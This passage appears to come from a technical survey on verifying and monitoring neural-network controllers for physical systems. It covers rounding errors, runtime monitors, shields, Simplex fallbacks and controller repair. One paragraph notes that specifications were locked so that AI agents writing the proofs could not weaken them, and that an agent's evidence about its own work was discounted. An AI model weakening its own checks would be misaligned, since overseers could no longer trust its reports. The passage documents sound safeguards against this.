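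One remedy is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. This protects against the verifier's own rounding errors but not the deployed computer's. In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds 100 and −100 first gets an interval from 0.4 to 0.4 and proves that the vehicle brakes, although the first computer gets 0. Only a verifier that adds in the first computer's order gets an interval from 0 to 1, which correctly doesn't prove that the vehicle brakes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness in general.

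A large enough margin covers both kinds of rounding. If a neuron adds n terms, the rounding error is at most about

n·u·S

in any order, where S is the sum of the terms' absolute values and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In the three-digit example, u is 0.005 and the bound is about 3, so an output of 0.4 is much too close to 0 to rely on. For a neuron in 32-bit arithmetic that adds 65 terms of size 10 or less, the bound is only about 0.0025. If the computer uses a common 16-bit format instead, the bound is about 21, which is useless. Later layers can also magnify errors from earlier ones, so the margin has to cover the whole network.

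The third option is to verify the deployed arithmetic, including every rounding step. Philipp's tools can do this for standard floating-point operations by translating them into logic on individual bits. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed output is computationally much harder than bounding the output in exact arithmetic, and the verifier also has to know the order of operations. For a small controller, it may be simplest to run the network in integer arithmetic. Integer sums don't depend on the order as long as no number overflows, so one proof covers every computer that follows the same rules for scaling and rounding between layers.

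### The network that actually runs

Engineers usually convert a trained network before they install it. They may change the file format, merge layers or store the weights with fewer bits. Each conversion produces a new function, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically carry over. It is therefore best to verify the file that the machine will load.

Matching hashes show that the machine has the right file, but the surrounding code can still use it wrongly. Suppose the network with the single hidden neuron takes distances in metres, but the code supplies feet. At nine metres from the wall, the network receives 29.5 and doesn't brake, although the proof for d ≤ 9 is valid. Running the original and installed controllers on the same recorded sensor data would reveal this error. But this is only a test, so it may miss a difference that appears in only a few states.

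The second party can also build the installed program from its source code and compare the result with the developer's version bit by bit. Philipp's project does this for its checkers. A match shows that the program came from the published source, which the second party can then examine for mistakes such as a wrong unit.

### Who does the checking

IEEE 1012, a standard for the verification and validation of systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence. *Technical independence* means the people checking took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible. *Managerial independence* means a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. *Financial independence* means the developer doesn't control the budget for the checking.

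For an invariant, technical independence depends on who wrote the conditions, who supplied the model and whose tool ran. With a proof object, the tool is the easiest of the three to settle, because the second party can run a checker instead of repeating the search. It can then spend most of its effort on the conditions and the model.

If the developer listed only d < 0 as unsafe, a second party that starts from this list may also overlook the lorry behind the vehicle. The second party should therefore write its own list of unsafe states before reading the developer's. It should also measure the brakes and sensors itself, preferably in conditions the developer's recordings don't cover, such as the icy stretch before the wall. Managerial independence allows it to insist on including the icy stretch even if the developer considers that irrelevant. Financial independence matters when the check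 leaves a condition undecided and someone has to pay for more work.

Philipp's project achieved partial technical independence without a second organisation, but no managerial or financial independence. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. Most proof formats have two checkers, written by different agents, and another agent repeated every test from a clean start because an agent's evidence about its own work didn't count. But the agents that wrote the second checker had read the definitions behind the first, so a mistake in those definitions could end up in both. A human reviewed the specifications but not the code or proofs, and the paper has a single author.

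### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

A proof checker only compares a proof with a written claim, so it can't detect a wrong model or specification. If the model leaves out ice on the road, a correct proof about dry roads will still pass. Philipp locks each specification after review so that the agents can't weaken it, but acknowledges that this can also lock in a wrong one. LLM2Cert's safety theorem, like that of Wooding and colleagues, covers runs only until they leave the chosen domain, and Lean's kernel doesn't check whether they stay inside it.

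A mistake in the assumptions can even make every claim provable. Suppose someone enters the domain as d ≤ 9 and d ≥ 10. No state satisfies both, so no counterexample exists. Adding the two inequalities gives 9 ≥ 10, and the checker accepts this as a proof without using the network. The second party can catch the mistake by asking for any state that satisfies the assumptions alone. It can also submit a network with a known flaw, such as the one that holds its speed at (7, 3), and check whether the verifier returns that state. In Philipp's project, reviewing agents search for counterexamples to a specification and keep them as tests for later versions.

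A wrong model is harder to find this way, because every query may be consistent with it. Someone has to compare the model with measurements from the real machine, and part of this comparison can continue while the machine is operating. The method of Teuber and colleagues builds on ModelPlex, which turns a model's assumptions into monitors that check whether the real system still behaves as the proof assumed.

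## Checking the invariant at runtime

A proved invariant can fail on the real machine if the model is wrong, and some certificates go into operation without a complete proof because the teacher ran out of time. In both cases it helps to keep checking while the machine runs. A monitor that checks whether the current state lies in the invariant raises the alarm too late. Suppose the braking vehicle is at (5, 3). The invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 requires a distance of 6 at speed 3, so the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle brakes fully. It still moves to (2, 2), then (0, 1), then (−1, 0), and hits the wall.

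Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a program can often monitor the critical property itself, stop when it fails and let the surrounding code handle the error, but a physical machine can't undo what it has done and try something else.

The first monitor that Yu and colleagues describe has a similar delay. It checks the certificate's conditions at each observed state, but the step condition also involves the next state, so the monitor can't check that condition until the next observation, after the machine has taken the step. The delay matters little when the purpose is to collect data for retraining.

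A safety margin can make the membership check trigger early enough. The vehicle's h falls by at most 5 in one step, when it accelerates from speed 2 to speed 3. If the monitor forces the vehicle to brake whenever h is below 5, the vehicle never leaves the invariant. But h is 4 at the initial state (10, 3), so the monitor would interfere at the start of a safe drive. Checking the proposed action one step ahead, as in the first section, avoids this. That works if the monitor has access to the action and one step is enough warning. Otherwise, the monitor has to check more steps ahead.

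### Verifying only what lies ahead

Henzinger and colleagues verify a certificate while the machine runs, and only for the states it could reach soon. At every observation, one part of their monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine can reach within a certain time, and the other part checks the certificate's condition throughout that region.

They motivate this by counting grid points. In the earlier example with six state variables, a grid over the whole state space needed a trillion points, but a grid along a single trajectory would need only about a hundred. A monitor would need more than that, because the trajectory isn't known in advance and the grid has to cover a region around it that widens with time. Still, this region is usually a tiny part of the state space.

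How far ahead the monitor must look depends partly on H (h in the paper), the time the machine needs to reach safety after an alarm, such as the time to stop. The monitor observes the state every ε seconds, and each check takes less than ε.

1. A check that starts at time t delivers its result by t + ε.
2. The machine relies on this result until the next one arrives, which may be as late as t + 2ε.
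3. If the next result is an alarm, the machine needs another H seconds.

The check that starts at t must therefore have a horizon of H + 2ε. If a vehicle takes 2 seconds to stop and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the horizon is 2.2 seconds. Slower checks can run in parallel, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, but they need a longer horizon. If each check took 0.3 seconds, the same reasoning would give 2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.4 seconds.

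Their theorem states that, after a pass, the certificate's condition holds along the machine's path for at least the next H seconds. It assumes that

- the predicted region really contains the path,
- the verifier is exact, so it passes a region only if the condition holds throughout,
- every check finishes within ε, and
- someone has already verified the first interval, of length H + ε, before the machine starts.

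The first assumption depends on the dynamics model. If the model leaves out an icy patch, the predicted region may not contain the vehicle's actual path, so passing the check does not show that the vehicle is safe.

The theorem also describes the path under the controller currently running. After an alarm, a fallback controller takes over and the path changes. To rely on the H seconds, the engineer also has to show that the fallback, starting from the state in which it takes over, can bring the machine to safety within that time.

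### The satellite study

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller picks a new thrust every 0.1 seconds. The monitor treats the controller as a black box and knows only the limits on its thrust. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space. At each step the monitor works as follows:

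1. It expands a region from the current state, allowing every thrust within the limits.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state by the end of the horizon, the check passes.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where h = 0.
4. It verifies the certificate on the piece around that point, then on neighbouring pieces along the boundary, as far as they lie in the region. If any piece fails, it triggers the fail-safe.

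A pass in step 2 means that no permitted thrust can make the satellite unsafe within the horizon, even if the certificate is wrong. A pass in step 4 relies on the certificate. It covers the controller's behaviour only if the condition holds for every permitted thrust, because the monitor has no information about which one the controller will choose. The paper's definition leaves open whether the condition must hold for every action or for at least one.

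The evaluation used four trained certificates of different sizes. They were first checked with SEEV, which verifies ReLU certificates over the whole state space. Then 323 simulated runs from random initial states were monitored, with horizons of 40 to 200 steps.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Static verification | Runs with a violation: 40 steps | 120 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
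| 4 × 8 | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | undecided after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | refuted in 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the certificate that SEEV couldn't decide, and raised no alarms for the two that SEEV had proved. The third certificate's figures beyond 40 steps may contain a copying error, because the passes and violations don't add up to 323 and the passes are identical to the fourth certificate's.

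Detections rise with the horizon because a larger region includes more of the boundary, but a violation may lie at a state that the satellite never visits. The study doesn't report how many runs would have become unsafe, so we can't tell how many of these alarms were useful. A short horizon that finds few violations doesn't necessarily make the monitor worse. With H = 2 seconds, the horizon would be only 22 steps. If the satellite can't reach an unsafe state in that time and 2 seconds is enough for the fallback, the monitor doesn't yet need to detect a flaw further away.

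Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 available, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may have to verify many pieces when the satellite is near the edge of the invariant. The slowest checks may therefore come when a delay is most dangerous. They add that a fail-safe may not always react in time if the system is already about to leave the invariant.

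### Betting against the certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues propose a test that uses observed states, without a dynamics model, to check whether a stochastic barrier B still satisfies the condition that B doesn't rise on average. A single rise is weak evidence that the condition has failed, so the monitor combines evidence from many steps, much as a gambler's balance combines the results of repeated bets that B will rise.

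The gambler starts with M = 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ ≥ 0 using only past observations. When B changes by δ, it multiplies M by

1 + λδ.

If the barrier condition holds, δ is at most 0 on average, so the average factor is at most 1 whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, which happens in at most 5% of runs with a valid barrier. The monitor can check M after every step without weakening this bound.

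The stake λ must be small enough that M never becomes negative. Since B is never negative, it can fall by at most its current value, so λ ≤ 1/B is enough. At B = 0.1 the largest stake is 10, and a rise in B to 0.12 then multiplies M by 1.2.

Within this limit, Cao, Wu and colleagues adapt the stake to recent changes in B. They divide a weighted sum of these changes by a weighted sum of their squares, giving older steps less weight, and stake nothing if the weighted sum of changes is negative. Without the weights, that sum would be the total change since the start, so if B fell early in the run and then climbed steadily, they would stake nothing until it rose back above its starting value.

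### Why the alarm can come too late

The limit on the stake also limits how quickly evidence can build up. If B rises at every step, each factor is at most

1 + (Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)/Bₜ = Bₜ₊₁/Bₜ.

Multiplying these ratios from the start of the run cancels everything in between, which leaves

Mₜ ≤ Bₜ/B₀.

With B₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, M can't reach 20 before B reaches 2, but a state can be unsafe as soon as B is 1. If B rises steadily, the vehicle may therefore crash before the alarm, whatever rule is used to set the stakes. An alarm is possible before B reaches 1 only if B₀ is below α.

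Runs in which B doesn't rise steadily can be easier to catch. If B falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the monitor stakes nothing, then climbs to 0.2 while the monitor stakes the maximum, M reaches 20. The monitor rarely does this well, because it raises its stake only after B has climbed part of the way.

The limit becomes more serious for a fleet. The bound α applies to each run, so 1,000 runs a day with α = 0.05 could produce 50 false alarms a day. An operator could divide α by 1,000 to keep the daily probability of any false alarm below 5%, but this raises the threshold to 20,000. If B rises steadily, an alarm before B = 1 would then require B₀ below 0.00005.

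A bound on false alarms doesn't limit missed hazards. A monitor that always stakes 0 keeps M at 1, so it satisfies every such bound but detects nothing. Even a valid barrier with B₀ = 0.1 allows up to 10% of runs to become unsafe, and those runs may contain no evidence against the barrier. Cao, Wu and colleagues state that their monitor looks for evidence against the barrier condition and doesn't predict whether a run will become unsafe.

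### How the test performed

The main experiments used α = 0.05 and a million simulated runs per system, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 initial states. On two systems with valid barriers, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any initial state. Always staking the maximum, which makes M equal to Bₜ/B₀, raised this to as much as 4.8%, still within the bound.

A disturbance added to an oscillator from step 100 onwards then made one of these barriers invalid. In another system, the controller and the barrier were both neural networks, and the barrier was invalid from the start. With adaptive stakes, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the initial states in the first system and 79% in the second. Always staking the maximum did so from only 18% and 24%, because it loses evidence whenever B falls.

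The threshold can also vary over the run. A *patient* threshold starts above 1/α and falls to 1/α by the end, which avoids alarms from brief early fluctuations. An *impatient* threshold starts below 1/α and rises to it, but this weakens the bound on false alarms. Cao, Wu and colleagues prove that a fixed schedule that drops below 1/α at any step cannot guarantee the level α for every possible evidence process.

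The disturbed oscillator's certificate was wrong, and 47% of runs raised an alarm with a patient threshold, but none became unsafe. In the system with two neural networks, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. The evidence in this system took about 300 steps to reach even the ordinary threshold of 20, so a monitor that watched only the first 100 steps raised no alarms.

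The most realistic experiment used π0.5, a pre-trained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its simulated tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The arm counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. The researchers trained one barrier per task on 20 runs without faults, aiming for an initial value of at most 0.05. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the motion commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each fault 30 times.

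| | Policy alone | With a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs that left the workspace | 83 of 180 | 19 of 180 |
| Faulty runs that completed the task | 12 of 180 | 10 of 180 |

The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. Evaluating the barrier and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step. When the monitor raised an alarm before the arm would have left the workspace, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Most of the missed exits were fast. In several combinations of task and fault, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

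These results depend on an impatient threshold with α = 0.1, which starts at about 3.7 instead of 10 and raises the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The stop would have left 40 unsafe runs with a constant threshold of 10, and 65 with the patient threshold. Even if we treat the 30 clean runs as independent, they only support a false-alarm rate below about 14% with 99% confidence. The experiment suggests that the test can prevent many slow failures, but a hazard that develops within two seconds needs a different check.

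### Comparing the machine with its model

Both monitors so far check a certificate. A monitor can also check the assumptions of the offline proof directly, which is especially useful when that proof is sound and the main doubt is about the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into a monitor that checks, at each step, whether the verified controller model permits the chosen action and whether the model could have moved from the previous state to the one just observed. If both checks always pass, the safety proof applies to this run of the real machine.

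For the vehicle, the model monitor checks that the controller brakes whenever d ≤ 9 and that distance and speed change as the model's two equations predict. Suppose the vehicle brakes at (9, 3) on a patch of ice and arrives at (6, 3) instead of (6, 2). The new state is still in the invariant, so a membership check passes, but the model monitor raises an alarm because the speed should have dropped to 2. If the brakes work from then on, the vehicle stops just in time. If it had first met the ice at (6, 3), the monitor would have detected the deviation only at (3, 3), too late for braking to help.

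Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes measurements, but the response is a best effort. The fallback also requires that the fault leave some braking power.

For a more complicated model, the second question, whether there is some control choice and some length of time that would connect the two observed states, is hard to answer directly. Before deployment, ModelPlex uses a proof in KeYmaera X to remove these "there is some" clauses, leaving only arithmetic on measured values. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares the resulting monitor with those in the Simplex architecture, which switches from an advanced controller to a simpler trusted one. A ModelPlex monitor comes with a correctness proof and covers the whole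 model, including the physics, while a Simplex monitor concentrates on the controls.

Real actuators don't follow commands exactly, so a monitor that required an exact match would raise constant alarms. The 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer therefore builds a tolerance into the model. If the controller commands braking at 5 and the proof allows an error of 0.5, the monitor checks whether any braking rate between 4.5 and 5.5 could have produced the observed change in speed. The offline proof has to cover the same range, since otherwise the monitor would accept behaviour that nobody has proved safe.

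This kind of monitor suits learned controllers because it needs only the network's chosen action, not its weights. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, a short proposal by Mitsch, suggests that such monitors can also check whether the environment meets the expectations set during training. One open problem it lists is how to compare safety margins in the simulator with those in operation. If h never fell below 1 in the vehicle's training runs but regularly falls to 0 on the road, something has probably changed, even though every state is still in the invariant.

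### What sensor error does to the checks

Every check above uses a measured state, which may differ from the true one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is only as valid as the representation through which it observes the system. For a camera-based controller, that representation may itself be a neural network.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) analyse sensors whose error never exceeds a known limit Δ. Their simplest monitor compares two consecutive measurements and accepts them if, according to the model, some true value within Δ of the first could lead to a true value within Δ of the second. For an aircraft that should fly at constant speed, with Δ = 0.1, the monitor accepts two speed readings that differ by up to 0.2.

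This allows slow drift. Readings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 pass, since no two neighbours differ by more than 0.15. Over n steps, the total deviation can reach 2Δ(n + 1), which for ten steps is 2.2, more than four times the original speed. An improved monitor also keeps the range of true speeds that are consistent with all readings so far:

| Reading | Speeds allowed by this reading | Speeds allowed by all readings |
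|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | none |

No constant speed explains the third reading, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Neither version protects against a sensor whose error exceeds its limit. The paper assumes that other software, which combines readings from several sensors, detects such faults. A constant error is particularly hard to detect. In the first section, a distance sensor that read two units too high caused the vehicle to hold its speed at (8, 3) and crash. The table shows that run with a monitor that assumes exact measurements.

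| True state | Measured state | Measured state in the invariant? | Measured step fits the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | (10, 3) | yes | |
| (5, 3) | (7, 3) | yes | yes |
| (2, 2) | (4, 2) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | yes | yes |
| (−1, 0), crash | (1, 0) | yes | yes |

The vehicle takes the same path from (5, 3) to the wall as it did at the start of this section, but this time there is no alarm. The error is the same before and after each step, so it cancels in d′ = d − v. A lookahead monitor would start its region from the wrong state. The sequential test would also compute B from the wrong states, and B might never rise.

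An engineer can allow for the error if they know it can be as large as two units. Mitsch and Platzer require the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true state the measurement permits. For the vehicle, this means braking at readings of 10 or less instead of 9 or less. A reading of 11 then means a true distance of at least 9, and the vehicle gets no closer than 6 in one step. But if the error grows to three units, the true distance at a reading of 11 may be only 8, and the vehicle can again crash even though every check passes. Detecting the larger error requires information from outside the loop, such as a second sensor of a different type or a marker at a known distance from the wall.

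## Overriding the controller and repairing it

When a check fails, the machine needs a different action at once, and an engineer later has to remove the cause. A shield supplies the different action. It allows an action that the network proposes only if every state that could follow lies in the invariant, and otherwise substitutes one that meets this condition. For the vehicle with the invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, this gives:

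| State | Proposed action | Next state | Distance required there | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | hold speed | (5, 3) | 6 | refuses |
| (8, 3) | brake | (5, 2) | 3 | allows |
| (7, 2) | accelerate | (5, 3) | 6 | refuses |
| (7, 2) | hold speed | (5, 2) | 3 | allows |

When an action can have several outcomes, the shield can allow it only if every outcome is inside the invariant. Suppose the road may slope downwards, so that a vehicle trying to hold its speed sometimes gains one unit. Holding at (7, 2) can then lead to (5, 2) or (5, 3), and the shield has to block it because (5, 3) is outside the invariant. At (8, 2) the shield can allow holding, because both (6, 2) and (6, 3) are inside.

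The shield also needs at least one action it can allow in each state of the invariant. In this example, braking is always allowed. A shield built on the set d ≥ 0 would have no action to allow at (1, 3), where every action leads to d = −2.

### Handing over control

A shield of this kind replaces single actions, whereas the *Simplex architecture* can hand control from the learned controller to a fallback controller for longer. Switching logic selects which controller runs. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a safe state *recoverable* if the fallback, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. The recoverable states are therefore an invariant of the closed loop when the fallback replaces the network.

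The fallback must keep the system inside the invariant from every state in which it might take over, including states that neither controller would normally visit. The switching logic must also use the fallback's own invariant. For example, with the worn brakes from an earlier section, a switch that still allows (6, 3) hands over too late.

Both the fallback and the switching logic must run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the fallback or the switching logic, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a good reason to run them on separate hardware from the network, although that doesn't help if all three components read the same wrong distance.

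### A fallback without a proof

Some good fallback controllers are themselves neural networks, or solve an optimisation problem at every step, which makes them hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. The switching logic checks a concrete sequence of commands and always keeps the last safe sequence in reserve.

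Suppose the vehicle is at (8, 2) and the network proposes holding its speed. The fallback adds a plan to brake twice:

(8, 2) → (6, 2) → (4, 1) → (3, 0).

The vehicle stops before the wall, so the switching logic allows the network's action and stores the two braking commands. At (6, 2), the network proposes accelerating. Even with full braking afterwards, this leads to

(6, 2) → (4, 3) → (1, 2) → (−1, 1),

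which is a crash. The switching logic rejects the proposal and carries out the first stored command, which takes the vehicle to (4, 1).

If the fallback produces a bad plan, the check rejects it, so a mistake by the fallback can reduce performance but not safety. The machine needs a safe plan before it starts, and each plan must end in a state where the machine can safely remain. The vehicle can stop anywhere before the wall, but an aircraft in flight can't stop and needs something like a holding pattern. The dynamics model must also be correct, because the check relies entirely on its predictions.

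Mehmood and colleagues proved the architecture safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Checking plans during operation takes time, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes black-box variants that use a stored safe plan whenever the check runs out of time.

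### The cost of delay

If an override takes effect only after a delay, the previous action continues in the meantime and the vehicle needs more room. Suppose the delay is one full step:

| Speed | Minimum distance without delay | With one step of delay while holding speed | With one step of delay while accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

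For example, a vehicle at speed 2 that is still accelerating covers 2 units, reaches speed 3 and then needs 6 more units to stop. The minimum distance therefore depends on the pending action, so the state must include that action. With two steps of delay, a vehicle holding speed 3 would need 12 units to stop. Since it may start at (10, 3), with only 10 units available, the start condition would fail, and so would the proof. Reducing the delay of the check can therefore enlarge the usable invariant as much as improving the brakes can.

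*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a simpler but cruder method. The designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step, and the fallback takes over when the state is outside the smaller set. This doesn't require predicting the effect of each action, but because the margin covers the worst action everywhere, the fallback can take over needlessly, as the previous section showed for the vehicle at (10, 3).

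### When to return control

If the shield checks every action, it can return control immediately without reducing safety, but the motion may be jerky. For example, if the network always commands acceleration, the shield brakes at (7, 2), which leads to (5, 1). It then allows the network to accelerate to (4, 2), where it has to brake again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore defines a separate switch for returning control. The fallback stays in charge for a minimum period, called the *dwell time*, to stabilise the system first. The network's next action may still be unsafe when the dwell time ends, so the ordinary check still has to apply.

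When the network can resume control also depends on why it was overridden. After a single bad proposal, it can resume once the vehicle has enough room again. If a monitor took over because the vehicle moved differently from its model, being inside the invariant no longer guarantees safety, because the invariant was proved for that model. The fallback should then bring the vehicle to a safe stop, and the network should stay off until someone has found the cause.

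### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. It applies to functions that are too complex for the usual methods or were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A learned controller would normally meet both conditions.

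The standard sets out the components of a runtime assurance system and gives requirements and recommended practices for each component and for the whole. It also explains how to determine the safe boundaries and what the system has to cover. The runtime assurance components must still meet design assurance requirements, but the burden of proof moves from the network to the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, which are usually much simpler. The title of an earlier version, whose revision Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss, limited it to unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general.

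### How much shields cost

A shield uses computing time at every step, and it may override actions that would have done no harm. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tried to reduce both costs with a tool called Aegis. They compared it with the program-based shield of Zhu and colleagues, which predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial there. For a quadcopter, this polynomial has 15 terms. Aegis's shield for the same task only compares two commands. It computes

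K = −0.48η − 1.29ω

from the angle η and its rate of change ω, and replaces the network's command with K if the two differ by more than 0.59.

Aegis first estimates a linear model of the system and searches for a linear fallback that it can prove safe on that model. It then chooses the threshold by running the network and the fallback together in simulation, looking for a value with few safety violations and few needless interventions. Shi and colleagues tested both tools on eight simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. These are the averages:

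| | Network alone | Zhu and colleagues' shield | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs per 1,000 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Added running time | | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | | 473 | 313 |

Aegis needed 2.2 times less additional time and 3.9 times less memory than the other shield, and intervened 1.5 times less often. But the two shields don't offer the same guarantee. Aegis's proof covers the linear fallback acting alone, not a system in which the network keeps control as long as its commands are close enough to the fallback's.

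If the vehicle's fallback always brakes, holding speed differs from braking by 1 at both (20, 3) and (6, 3). A threshold below 1 therefore forces the vehicle to brake 20 units from the wall, while a threshold of 1 or more allows it to hold its speed at (6, 3), after which it can't stop in time. Aegis's fallbacks depend on the state, which makes the comparison more informative, but the size of the difference still doesn't establish what state the action leads to.

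Shi and colleagues' own tests confirm that safety depends heavily on the threshold. With random thresholds, an average of 117 runs per 1,000 were unsafe, more than with no shield. The clean results with tuned thresholds are therefore statistical evidence about simulated runs, not a proof. The shield also lost most of the network's performance advantage. The network alone settled in 13.3 steps on average, the fallback alone in 25.1, and the network with Aegis in 23.6.

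### Shielding only where it is needed

Another way to save time is to prove in advance where the network needs no supervision. In the vehicle's proof, every action is safe at d ≥ 10, so a shield only has to run at d ≤ 9. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to trained networks:

1. A sampling method divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that contain a violation.
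2. Marabou, the network verifier from an earlier section, tries to prove the regions that look safe. Any region that fails joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 in one task, into fewer and larger ones, so that the machine can quickly look up whether it is in one of them.

In operation, the shield runs only inside the merged regions. These contain every unsafe state but may also contain some safe ones, which adds a little time.

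In a task where an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions, five of Corsi and colleagues' best controllers had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found inputs for which each of them behaved unsafely. A permanently active shield made runs take 31 to 40 times as long as without a shield, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. With verification-guided shielding, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller.

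In a robot navigation task, the factor fell from between 4.4 and 4.8 to between 1.5 and 3.6. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. The division into regions also depends on the network's exact weights, so after retraining, an engineer has to repeat the division before switching off the shield in any region. A shield that is always active needs no such update.

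### Repair from observed violations

If the shield keeps intervening in the same situation, it makes sense to change the controller once the engineer has confirmed that the controller was at fault. For example, if the network braked on ice and the vehicle didn't slow down, the network did the right thing and the model needs correcting.

Yu and colleagues, whose retraining method was described earlier, assume that the controller, the certificate or both are at fault. They use one of two monitors to collect examples. The *certificate policy monitor* flags a state if it is unsafe or breaks one of the certificate's conditions. One condition is dh/dt + h ≥ 0, which they call the *non-decreasing condition* even though it allows h to decrease. The monitor checks it by estimating dh/dt from two consecutive observations.

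The *predictive policy monitor* estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, a state where h < 0, or a state where the non-decreasing condition fails. It searches for the quickest route to such a state under a limit on acceleration, and raises a warning if the time is below a chosen threshold. Because the search is approximate, it may miss the quickest route and overestimate the time left.

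The retraining loop works as follows:

1. Start the system from a random sample of initial states and record each run.
2. Collect every state that the monitor flags.
3. Sort these states into initial states, unsafe states and states with h ≥ 0, one group for each term of the training loss.
4. Retrain the certificate and, if necessary, the controller on these states.

The main experiment simulated a delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, each with 1,200 observations 0.1 seconds apart, and evaluated the retrained networks on 50 further runs. Their baseline was a simple monitor that flags only unsafe states.

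| | Time spent in safe states | Time with h ≥ 0 | Time the non-decreasing condition held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Simple monitor | 96.61% | | |
| Certificate policy monitor | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive policy monitor, best setting | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The certificate helped even though it was wrong at first, because it drew attention to dangerous states before a collision. The certificate policy monitor flagged fewer violations than the simple monitor (548 versus 878), so its better result didn't come from having more examples.

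The repaired drone is safer, but these figures rule out a proof of safety. The safety rate is the share of time spent in safe states, not the share of safe runs. If the 50 test runs lasted two minutes, like the monitored ones, the drone spent about one second of each run in an unsafe state on average. The drone was in unsafe states 0.87% of the time, but h was nonnegative practically all the time. The repaired certificate must therefore be nonnegative at some unsafe states, which violates the safety condition. The non-decreasing condition also failed at least 8% of the time, as measured from consecutive observations.

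Yu and colleagues warn that a repair could make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend repair for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90%. Repair looks useful for producing better candidates because it needs no dynamics model, but a repaired controller still needs the same checks as any new one.

### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

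Two papers from 2026 combine repair with a new proof. Both methods are designed to leave most of the controller unchanged, so that the repair doesn't introduce new faults elsewhere.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verified system and adds an obstacle that was absent during training. For the vehicle, this could be a box that sticks out one unit from the wall, making every state with d < 1 unsafe. Subtracting 1 from the certificate is then enough to repair it, since the new invariant, d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 + 1, meets all three conditions with the old controller.

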